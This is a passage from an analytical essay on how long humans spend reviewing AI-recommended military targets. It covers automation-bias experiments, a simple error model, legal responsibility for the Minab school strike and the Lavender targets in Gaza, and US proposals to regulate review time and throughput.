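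Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* studies the task closest to the accept-or-reject decision in targeting. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. Showing them more about how the system had reached its advice helped overall but did not eliminate the effect of time pressure. Detailed explanations take time to read, so they may be of limited use to someone with a quota of 80 targets an hour.

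### Hurried radiologists and wrong advice

Radiologists do similar work to target reviewers when they search images for a few important findings, and hospitals can time them. *The tradeoff dilemma*, in Applied Radiology, describes a pilot study in which five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in six of 60 scans at normal speed (10%) and in 16 of 60 at double speed (27%). Four of the five did worse when hurried. Five of the major misses at double speed were in the simplest cases, so the radiologists missed more than subtle findings when they hurried.

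The sample is tiny. If the scans are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the increase runs from three to 30 percentage points. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that two critics, Muroff and Berlin, warned against generalising from a few radiologists reading a few scans to whole practices.

If the rates are about right, though, total errors over a working day rise more than the error rate does, because a radiologist who reads twice as fast for the same number of hours also reads twice as many scans. In the time it takes to read 60 scans with six major misses at normal speed, the faster radiologist reads 120 with 32. Targeting has the same problem when commanders use the time saved on each review to process more targets.

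Wrong advice can harm accuracy more than a rushed review does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers supplied the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs. The initial run of correct suggestions resembles what happened with Lavender, whose users reportedly relaxed their checks after it seemed to be right most of the time.

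Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback on radiographs raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. These participants had given their own diagnosis before they saw the feedback, which may be one reason wrong feedback reduced their accuracy less.

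In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested time pressure and wrong advice together. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimates. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test.

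Bad advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 cases, or 7%. Of these reversals, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without, though with so few cases the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency. Haste did make the reversals worse, raising the average error in those cases from 19 percentage points to 28. Across all the images, the experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when hurried. A countdown is an artificial kind of pressure, as Rosbach and colleagues note, and pathologists are usually rushed by their backlog of cases instead.

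### How many errors get through

The number of wrong targets left after review is W = N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 10% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 20% of the errors leave 80 wrong targets, while those who catch 80% leave 20.

How much time it takes to get from 20% to 80% depends on the kind of error. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so more time and attention should help. They miss more of the faint ones systematically, and a second look is then likely to fail like the first. A simple way to include both is

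c = m × (1 − exp(−t / k))

Here t is the review time, and m is the share of errors that a reviewer could find in the available material given unlimited time. The constant k is the number of seconds the reviewer takes to find 63% of those findable errors. The table uses k = 60 and compares a reviewer who can open the full file (m = 80%) with one who sees only the software's own summary (m = 20%). All of these values are invented.

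| Time per target | Reviewer hours for 1,000 targets | Wrong targets left, full file | Wrong targets left, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 77 | 94 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 49 | 87 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 24 | 81 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 20 | 80 |

When reviewers have the full file, extending the review from 20 seconds to three minutes per target takes about 44 more hours in total and stops 53 more wrong targets. Extending it to ten minutes takes another 117 hours and stops four more. A reviewer with only the summary misses 80 wrong targets at ten minutes per target, slightly more than a reviewer with the full file misses at 20 seconds.

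In practice, longer review may have a weaker or stronger effect on how many errors are caught, and the effect will differ between targets such as an airfield and a man with a phone. An armed force could estimate the effect for its own reviewers by planting errors among real recommendations. Without such a test, nobody can say whether a particular team would catch more errors with another minute per target or with access to better evidence.

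### When more time changes nothing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments that gave participants unlimited time but limited evidence. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

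When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% in the second (423 people). Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. They could look at the image for as long as they wanted, but the symbol was no longer displayed, so nothing on the screen could show them which answer was right. Participants who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it.

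Members of the public in Kahn and colleagues' study followed wrong advice only about 18% of the time, even with ten seconds or less per aircraft. They could see the wings and tail and compare them with a guide. The tasks and participants differ too much from Holbrook's for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that having something to check matters more than having time to think. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the software used, or whose file is years out of date, as it was at Minab, is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

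Extra time also helps little if reviewers can't reject a target. The catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice multiplied by the share of those they can stop. A team that notices 80% of wrong targets but can stop only a quarter of them has a catch rate of 20%. Doubling the review time might raise the share noticed to 90%, but the catch rate would rise only to 22.5%. Formal authority to reject targets may not be enough if superiors are shouting for more, as they reportedly did in Gaza.

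An army can lengthen the average review by adding reviewers or by having the same people work longer. Extending shifts from eight hours to 12 gives each target 50% more review time, but tired reviewers may catch fewer errors in the later hours. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports that radiologists in a Dutch-led study worked 21% harder than usual on days when they made a diagnostic error. Some of that gap would appear even if the risk per scan never changed, because a day with more scans offers more chances for an error. The same study found no significant rise in errors towards the end of the day, so it is stronger evidence for limiting workload than for limiting shift length.

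### The case for faster review

Software that takes over clerical work can give people more time for judgment. Drew Cukor recalled that analysts once spent only 3% of their time on analysis, which would be 36 seconds of a 20-minute job. If software cut the time spent getting data to two minutes, an analyst could spend 18 minutes on analysis and still finish on time, or keep to 36 seconds and process nearly eight times as many targets. Whoever sets the quota makes that choice.

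There is also good evidence that people sometimes use extra time badly. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have alone. The follow-up suggests that time pressure has this benefit only when the target is hard to find. The case for haste is stronger in air defence than for deliberate strikes, where a wrongly rejected target can usually wait.

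Rosbach and colleagues' results also offer some support for fast review. Pathologists who had the AI's help and a ten-second countdown were off by 12.2 percentage points on average, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone without a countdown. But the average doesn't show what happened at the 25% threshold. The experts crossed it to agree with the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those cases they went from right to wrong. A decision to strike also has a threshold, so a small average error doesn't rule out putting someone on the wrong side of it.

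### What a reviewer's speed predicts

Speed alone is an unreliable way to compare reviewers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, which found that reporting speed contributed less to radiology errors than other human and technical factors. According to an article in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Bulletin*, there is no valid evidence that fast readers are reckless or slow ones more careful. A fast reader may have seen thousands more scans or get easier ones.

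The pilot study's result is compatible with this, because it compared radiologists with themselves, and they did worse when pushed to double their normal pace. For targeting, a sudden drop in an analyst's usual review time on similar targets is therefore better evidence of trouble than a difference in speed between analysts. It isn't proof, since a new tool may have removed some clerical work, or the analyst may have improved with practice.

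A long review can also be a sign of inattention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* found that people whose attention drifted took longer over images without a target, and that this drifting explained much of why they missed rare targets. An analyst whose mind wandered could therefore appear careful in a log of review times.

Review time is most informative when it is very short, because it can show that a check wasn't done. If opening the original intelligence and comparing two dated photographs takes at least 90 seconds, a reviewer who decided in 20 seconds didn't do both. A ten-minute review allows enough time for the check but doesn't show that it was done, since the reviewer could have spent most of that time waiting for the photographs to load.

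## Who is responsible when a review of seconds lets an error through?

The attacking state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because nobody has to prove what any one person intended. Criminal cases against individuals are much harder because a prosecutor must show intent or, in some courts, recklessness, and everyone involved can say they relied on somebody else's check. A log of one 20-second review would be weak evidence against the analyst, but logs of thousands of such reviews would be stronger evidence against commanders who knew about them and let them continue.

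### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or orders one must take every feasible step to check that the target isn't civilian. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances, which depends on the information, time and equipment available. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide may have done everything feasible by sending an IFF query, whereas a planner choosing a warehouse for next week also has time to ask for a new photograph.

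Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. An attacker who checked sensibly and still got it wrong hasn't broken the rule. But commanders can't plead ignorance if they made no effort to find out. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that any reasonable commander would have satellite images updated regularly, so that forces don't have to act blindly when time is short. Senior commanders have a greater duty here because they can arrange those updates, while an analyst on shift can't.

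Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, still binds both, and the United States agrees that the duty to take precautions is part of it. But it interprets that duty fairly leniently. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, according to Kumar, people should judge targets in good faith on the information they have, and mistaken attacks don't in themselves breach the duty. Australia, France and the Netherlands interpret the duty as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites and civilian life before an attack.

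Since 2023 the US manual has also required forces to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A reviewer who has time to read only the software's recommendation must therefore decide whether the recommendation alone is enough to overturn that presumption.

No treaty sets a minimum review time or a fixed list of checks, because attacks differ too much. A minimum long enough for the warehouse could get an air-defence crew killed, while one short enough for the crew would permit the 20-second check in Gaza. This flexibility makes the duty to take precautions harder to enforce. Rona (2026), who helped draft the detailed definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court (ICC), writes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters of the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, deliberately left failure to take precautions off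 its list of war crimes. They thought the standard was too vague to justify punishment.

### Does a 20-second review breach the duty?

Some argue that a reviewer who accepts a target in 20 seconds breaches the duty to verify it, because that is too little time to open a file and compare two sources. The usual reply is that the whole force is responsible for verification, and the last reviewer may only be confirming weeks of work by others.

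The reply is correct about the law. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that the duty of care applies throughout planning and execution, and that US doctrine divides verification among the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), Central Command's targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander. If the agencies vetted an airfield last week, 20 seconds of further review may be plenty.

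But the earlier checks must have actually happened, and they must have used different evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and three reviewers in turn each catch half of the errors that reach them. If their checks are independent, 12 or 13 wrong targets get through, each with three approvals. If all three look for the same warning signs in the same database entry, the second and third find nothing that the first missed, and 50 wrong targets get through, also with three approvals each.

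Commanders need to know something about the checks they rely on. Völkerrechtsblog, citing a commentary on the protocol, says that a commander attacking from a distance will normally depend on intelligence services but must still assess how reliable their information is. The blog applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that a human final decision doesn't satisfy this duty if opaque or poorly tested software shaped the information.

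If the Israeli officers' account is right, the reply fails in Gaza, because B. could not rely on an earlier check of each man, only on a test of Lavender's accuracy on a sample. The army could probably have checked more while it waited for these men to go home. But if trained analysts examined the intelligence on every target, as the Israeli military's rules require, it might not have mattered that B. spent only 20 seconds on each.

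At Minab, other people had looked at the building before the strike, but the database entry was still wrong. A planner was entitled to rely on colleagues' work only as far as it was reasonable to think the work was current.

### The analyst

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime. An analyst who honestly mistakes a civilian for a militant lacks that intent, even if the check was careless. Rona adds that people low in the chain of command are criminally liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful, such as an order to kill prisoners. An order to review targets quickly is unlikely to be manifestly unlawful.

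Military discipline is a more realistic route. US service members commit an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice if they are derelict in their duties. Just Security explains that a prosecutor must show that the person had a duty, knew of it or should have known, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the person meant to hit a civilian. An analyst who skipped a required check of an entry against a recent photograph could face a court martial.

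However, Article 92 covers only people in uniform, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst at the DIA. It also poorly fits an analyst who followed a bad procedure. If B.'s army had the same offence, he could answer that he had done the check his superiors required. He could have objected to the procedure, but following it more carefully would not have caught Lavender's usual mistakes.

### The commander who approves the strike

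A commander who approves an attack might commit a crime personally, or might answer for crimes by subordinates.

Whether a commander is personally guilty of a crime often depends on whether they were reckless, meaning that they knowingly took a serious and unjustifiable risk. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A commander who approves a target list after hearing that the data is old may be reckless, while one who wrongly assumes that the data is current may only be negligent.

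Courts and governments disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar cites the 2003 Galić judgment, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town despite a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would fall short at the ICC, according to Just Security. The US military usually takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. One court could therefore treat a hurried approval as a war crime while another treated it as a mistake.

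Prosecutors can also try to infer a commander's state of mind from how poorly the target was checked. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so apparent that those responsible could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk of an unlawful attack.

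That goes too far on the evidence available when she wrote. The playground was obvious in a recent image, but whoever approved the list may never have seen one. Failing to look is reckless if the person knew the data might be out of date. What commanders had heard about the age of their data therefore matters more than how obvious the school was from above.

The other route is command responsibility, under which superiors answer for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Just Security describes the Rome Statute's test as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but that is the test for civilian superiors. The statute holds military commanders to a stricter standard, which also covers those who "should have known".

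Even the stricter standard of command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analysts made an honest mistake, they committed no war crime, so the commander can't be held responsible for one under this doctrine. It is therefore easier to apply to a commander who ignored a massacre than to one whose own procedure caused the error.

### The people who set staffing, quotas and error rates

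Rona thinks the people who made the policies behind the Minab strike are easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. Commanders could face charges for policies they knew, or should have known, would lead to deadly violations. Rona suggests that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's call for "maximum lethality" over "tepid legality" could count against him, but only if a prosecutor could connect it to changes in the rules that led to the attack.

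Cutting the civilian-harm staff was a more concrete decision than giving a speech, but it would still be hard to prove that the cuts led to the strike. A prosecutor would have to show that the missing staff would have examined the school and stopped the strike.

Accepted error rates raise a different possibility. Suppose an official approves a list in which 10% of the names are wrong, and the review catches none of the errors. The chance that at least one of n attacks is aimed at the wrong person is

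P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

An analyst who approves one name has a 10% chance of being wrong. Across 50 names, the chance of at least one error is 99.5%, and an official whose policy covers 1,000 names should expect about 100 errors. That official can be almost certain that the policy will lead to attacks on the wrong people, even without knowing which ones. The Rome Statute's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something will happen in the ordinary course of events, so under the statute's text the official is closer to a crime than the analyst is.

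A defence lawyer would answer that every army knows it will sometimes hit the wrong target, and that this can't make every campaign criminal. Courts usually examine particular attacks, and the Israeli army aimed each of these at somebody it believed was a militant. The prosecution would have a stronger case against an official who knew the error rate and still dropped a practical check that could reduce it. If Abraham's sources are right, somebody in the army did this in October 2023.

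The ICC's jurisdiction also depends on where the attack took place. As Rona points out, it has no jurisdiction over Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. It has claimed jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine joined in 2015, but Israel disputes that claim.

### The state

A state is responsible when its armed forces breach international law, including by failing to take feasible precautions, even if no one committed a crime. The analyst, the commander and the official who set the quota all act for the same state, so the state can't avoid responsibility by saying that one of them relied on another. Kumar writes that a state in breach owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must prosecute war crimes by its own forces.

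State responsibility is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States can veto UN Security Council resolutions. US law also bars most claims against the government over combat. The Pentagon sometimes makes voluntary payments without admitting wrongdoing. The families of the Vincennes victims waited eight years for a settlement between the United States and Iran.

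Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points out that an attack can kill the wrong people even though nobody acted wilfully and the state broke no rule, for instance when a careful reviewer saw good but misleading evidence. The victims then get nothing under either criminal law or the law of state responsibility. Even when a state owes reparation, the victims may not receive it. Crootof has long argued for mechanisms to compensate civilians for wartime accidents, partly to give armed forces a reason to prevent such accidents.

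Armed forces might come to accept compensation as a small expense and keep reviewing targets carelessly. After the 2015 Kunduz hospital strike, the United States paid about $6,000 for each death. Even at that rate, if 44 extra hours of review prevented 53 wrongful deaths, the payments avoided would be $318,000, far more than the reviewers' wages. This comparison assumes that money is what limits review, but a commander who wants to strike before the enemy moves may care more about time than about wages.

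### The supplier

Victims have little chance of winning a claim against the software company. Crootof writes that US military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians suffer the consequences of defects. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. A US appeals court rejected their case in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because the claims arose from combat.

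Even without that protection, a claimant would have to show that the product was defective, and the military may have chosen the data and the settings. Bo argues that planners can select the datasets such platforms use and set the platforms to flag old data, so failing to do so would itself breach the duty to take precautions. That would make the armed forces responsible, and Palantir's statement that it isn't responsible for the underlying data is consistent with that. But Bo's argument holds only if users had a working warning to switch on. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence at Minab and it didn't, which could have been because of a setting, a missing feature or a fault.

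Crootof doesn't think companies can be relied on to prevent misuse, because they want more contracts and usually have a strong incentive to promote their products. If a company overstated how well its software caught errors, the Pentagon might have a complaint under the contract, but that wouldn't help the victims.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to the person nearest to an automated system when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, despite having had little control over the system.

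An analyst who signs off 80 targets an hour is an obvious person to blame if a strike goes wrong. The software chose the targets, other people supplied the data and a superior set the pace, but the analyst's name is on the approval. Investigators can truthfully report that a human made the final check, then call the failure human error without examining whether the check could have worked.

The older air-defence cases give the idea some support. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director, and the only letter of censure after the Vincennes shootdown went to the captain's air-defence adviser. But the adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him and didn't look, so being close to the machine doesn't by itself make someone a scapegoat. A fair judgment depends on what the person could have done with the time, information and authority they had.

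Rona worries about the opposite problem. He argues that when responsibility is spread between software and several people, it becomes difficult to hold any one person to account, and each has less reason to prevent mistakes. Both problems can occur in the same case, because a disciplinary board or a newspaper can blame the nearest person even if nobody is held criminally responsible. An army that wants to protect its procedures may find it convenient to discipline a junior officer mildly.

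### What lawyers concluded about Minab

Many lawyers think the United States probably failed in its duty to verify the school. Kumar reports that more than 100 US-based international law experts said in April that the strike likely violated the law of war, and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Human Rights Watch, where Kumar works, said the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Lawyers disagree more about whether the strike also broke the rule against attacking civilian objects. Rona doubts that it did, assuming the mistake was honest. A Just Security article argues that the rule is objective, although the United States excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

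The UN fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September 2026, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", as quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) on the antiwar news site Antiwar.com. It also ruled out a stray missile, finding that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) from the activist outlet YAC News.

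The mission therefore took the broader view of "wilfully", which the US military rejects. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission can't bring criminal cases, but Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that it did call for full compensation for the victims. The mission had no answers from the United States to its questions and no full account of the Pentagon's inquiry, which is a serious gap in a finding about what people knew.

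Some of the criticism came from people who do not defend the war. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

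"Indiscriminate" is an awkward word for a precise missile strike on a building that planners selected. As Rona wrote in March, lawyers normally use the term when an attacker is indifferent to what gets hit. Not bothering to check what a building is could amount to such indifference, especially if the attacker knew the file was old. If investigators confirm that senior commanders disregarded warnings about old data, as CNN's sources said, that would be much better evidence of recklessness than the wrong entry alone.

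In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) consider whether the strike violated the law of war. They turn to US accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Separating the two issues makes sense because a state can break the law in a way that leaves nobody to prosecute.

Rona argues that a US court could try someone under the War Crimes Act. The Act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take all necessary steps, as far as possible, to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Schools aren't on the list, so a court would have to read it broadly enough to include them. Rona sees no chance of a prosecution under the present administration, but the Act allows the death penalty for war crimes that cause death, so there is no time limit on prosecuting them later. Just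 Security discusses the Act's provisions on murder and intentional injury but calls a dereliction charge more realistic.

Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not AI contributed to the error. Just Security's account of the legal review supports this view, because a military lawyer who saw only the old classification would have had no reason to object. Crootof also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The problem was known long before Maven, and the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm.

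Blaming a process can leave no person accountable. Somebody decided which checks to require and which staff to cut, and investigators would need to identify those people. Kumar connects the process to these people by treating the loss of safeguards as possible evidence of recklessness. That evidence would count most against officials who had heard that particular cuts would leave targets unchecked.

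The later missiles raise the separate question of whether anyone could have stopped them after the first hit. The UN mission found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart, and that the second struck a floor children had moved to. Just Security, which counts three missiles, asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact. If the later missiles were already in flight and nobody could redirect them in time, only the check before launch could have prevented those hits. If somebody could have stopped the second missile, investigators should find out what that person saw.

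### The Kunduz precedent

In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The charity had given US forces the hospital's coordinates, but the crew mistook it for a building the Taliban had seized. As at Minab, someone in the US military had information that could have prevented the attack, but it didn't reach the people who needed it in time.

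The US military's inquiry found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. According to Kumar, it still decided the strikes weren't war crimes, because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The military disciplined 16 people through administrative measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges.

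If the Pentagon applies the same reasoning to Minab, outdated data will lead to reprimands at most, unless investigators find that somebody knew about the school. But responsibility could extend further in this case, because time pressure is a much better excuse for the crew at Kunduz than for whoever approved an old target list before the Iran war. The Kunduz crew made their mistake during a night operation in support of troops on the ground, while the Minab entry had been wrong for about a decade and the United States chose the date of the attack.

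The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is closer to Minab because it also resulted from outdated location data. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Kumar writes that US inquiries from Belgrade to the 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, focused on the rules of engagement and didn't investigate possible war crimes. An inquiry with those limits is unlikely to examine whether a commander knowingly accepted too little checking.

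### What a record of review times could prove

Suppose a log shows that an analyst accepted a school as a military target after 20 seconds. The analyst might have skipped a required check, but they might also have studied the file the day before or been ordered to confirm only the coordinates. In a well-run team, perhaps one review in ten is that short because the target is familiar. At 600 targets a shift, that would be 60 short reviews, most of them harmless. The log would be a reason to question the analyst, but it would not be nearly enough to prove recklessness.

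Now suppose that 570 of the 600 reviews took under 20 seconds, and the pattern continued for weeks. Familiar targets could hardly explain so many short reviews. If the required check takes at least 90 seconds, the team wasn't doing it, and a commander who received the figures every morning would struggle to deny that. The log could then support a charge that the commander tolerated dereliction, and help show that the state failed to take feasible precautions.

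A prosecutor would need more than short review times to show recklessness about civilian deaths, because short reviews can be safe if the recommendations are accurate or other people have verified them. The prosecutor would also want the error rate, the rejection rate and proof that the commander had seen both. The Lavender evidence could be damaging because a test found 10% of names wrong and the check that followed could catch hardly any of those errors. In the Minab case, the warnings that commanders reportedly received would matter more than any review times.

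Commanders could fairly object to the use of such logs in court. After a disaster, a short review looks reckless even if thousands of similar reviews caused no harm, so a court would have to judge the pattern by what the commander knew beforehand. An air-defence commander may also have had no time for a longer review. Such judgments take time, and Trumbull (2026) warns in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is poorly suited to providing the clarity people want immediately after civilians die.

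A more troubling objection is that armed forces might stop collecting the evidence. The evidence that the Israeli army knew about a 10% error rate comes from its own test. An army that never tested its software could plead ignorance. The "should have known" standard partly addresses this, because a court can ask why a commander approved thousands of targets without finding out how many were wrong. But the Rome Statute applies that standard only to commanders whose subordinates committed crimes. It requires intent and knowledge for a commander's own decisions, so a commander whose army kept no records would still be harder to prosecute.

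## Should review time or throughput be regulated?

None of the main rules on military AI sets a minimum review time or limits how many recommended targets one person may decide on, and neither do the bills Congress considered in 2026. A limit on each reviewer's workload makes most sense for planned strikes, where it would mainly require extra staff. A minimum review time would be least suitable in air defence, where a crew may have only a minute. Neither rule would help much unless someone also tested whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

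### What current rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive's one rule about time is that an autonomous weapon must finish an engagement within the period its commander intended, and otherwise stop or get further input from the operator. This rule limits how long a machine can act alone but sets no minimum review time, so an operator could comply with it after looking at a target for two seconds.

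The directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets mostly falls outside it. A planner who accepts a building Maven suggested as a target and passes it to a pilot isn't using an autonomous weapon, however little the planner checked.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in a memorandum on 5 June 2026. The memorandum also tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable and preserving clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon could add a workload limit to the new version without waiting for Congress, but it could remove the limit just as easily.

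The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its training provision, under which people who use military AI or approve its use should understand its limits well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A state could meet this provision by training its reviewers well and still give them 20 seconds per target.

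A May 2025 draft from the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but again gave no figure. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted to start negotiating a rulebook. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered Lavender or Maven, because a person formally accepts each target.

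The closest thing to a workload limit in US targeting is the Joint Chiefs' guideline of about 20 candidate targets per vetting session, which doesn't apply if commanders skip vetting.

### What Congress has proposed

The most specific proposal came in July 2026 from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would cover any use of force involving an AI-enabled system. For the first five years, it would require a commander or operator to verify each target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

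Checking a second source is usually better than spending more time on the first, but the bill's wording might not have protected the school in Minab. A planner could have counted the outdated database entry as a source that AI had not generated. B., the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, apparently listened to intercepted audio, and an army could call that a second source. The bill doesn't require the second source to be recent or independent of the data the software used.

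Beyer's bill would also make the Pentagon report to Congress on how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force, but it wouldn't require a count of the wrong targets that reviewers caught. Members of Congress would therefore learn the drawbacks of the checks but not the benefits. If a check stopped an attack on a school, the report would list it as a prevented use of force.

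Both versions of the annual defence bill for 2027 deal with decision-support systems. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". He argues that a conventional planning staff contains many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how AI reached its plan.

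The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more detailed. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a comparison of the main proposals, explains that the committee's version covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would sort systems into two tiers of risk, set a required level of human judgment for each, and have personnel trained to question or override the software's output. Liang adds that systems would have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

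Several senators had introduced bills of their own, and some contain the beginnings of a rule on review:

- Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a designated human commander for each use of these weapons, in the summary from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). It would also require detailed records of how targets were selected and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.
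- Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Congress' *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for an extra review.
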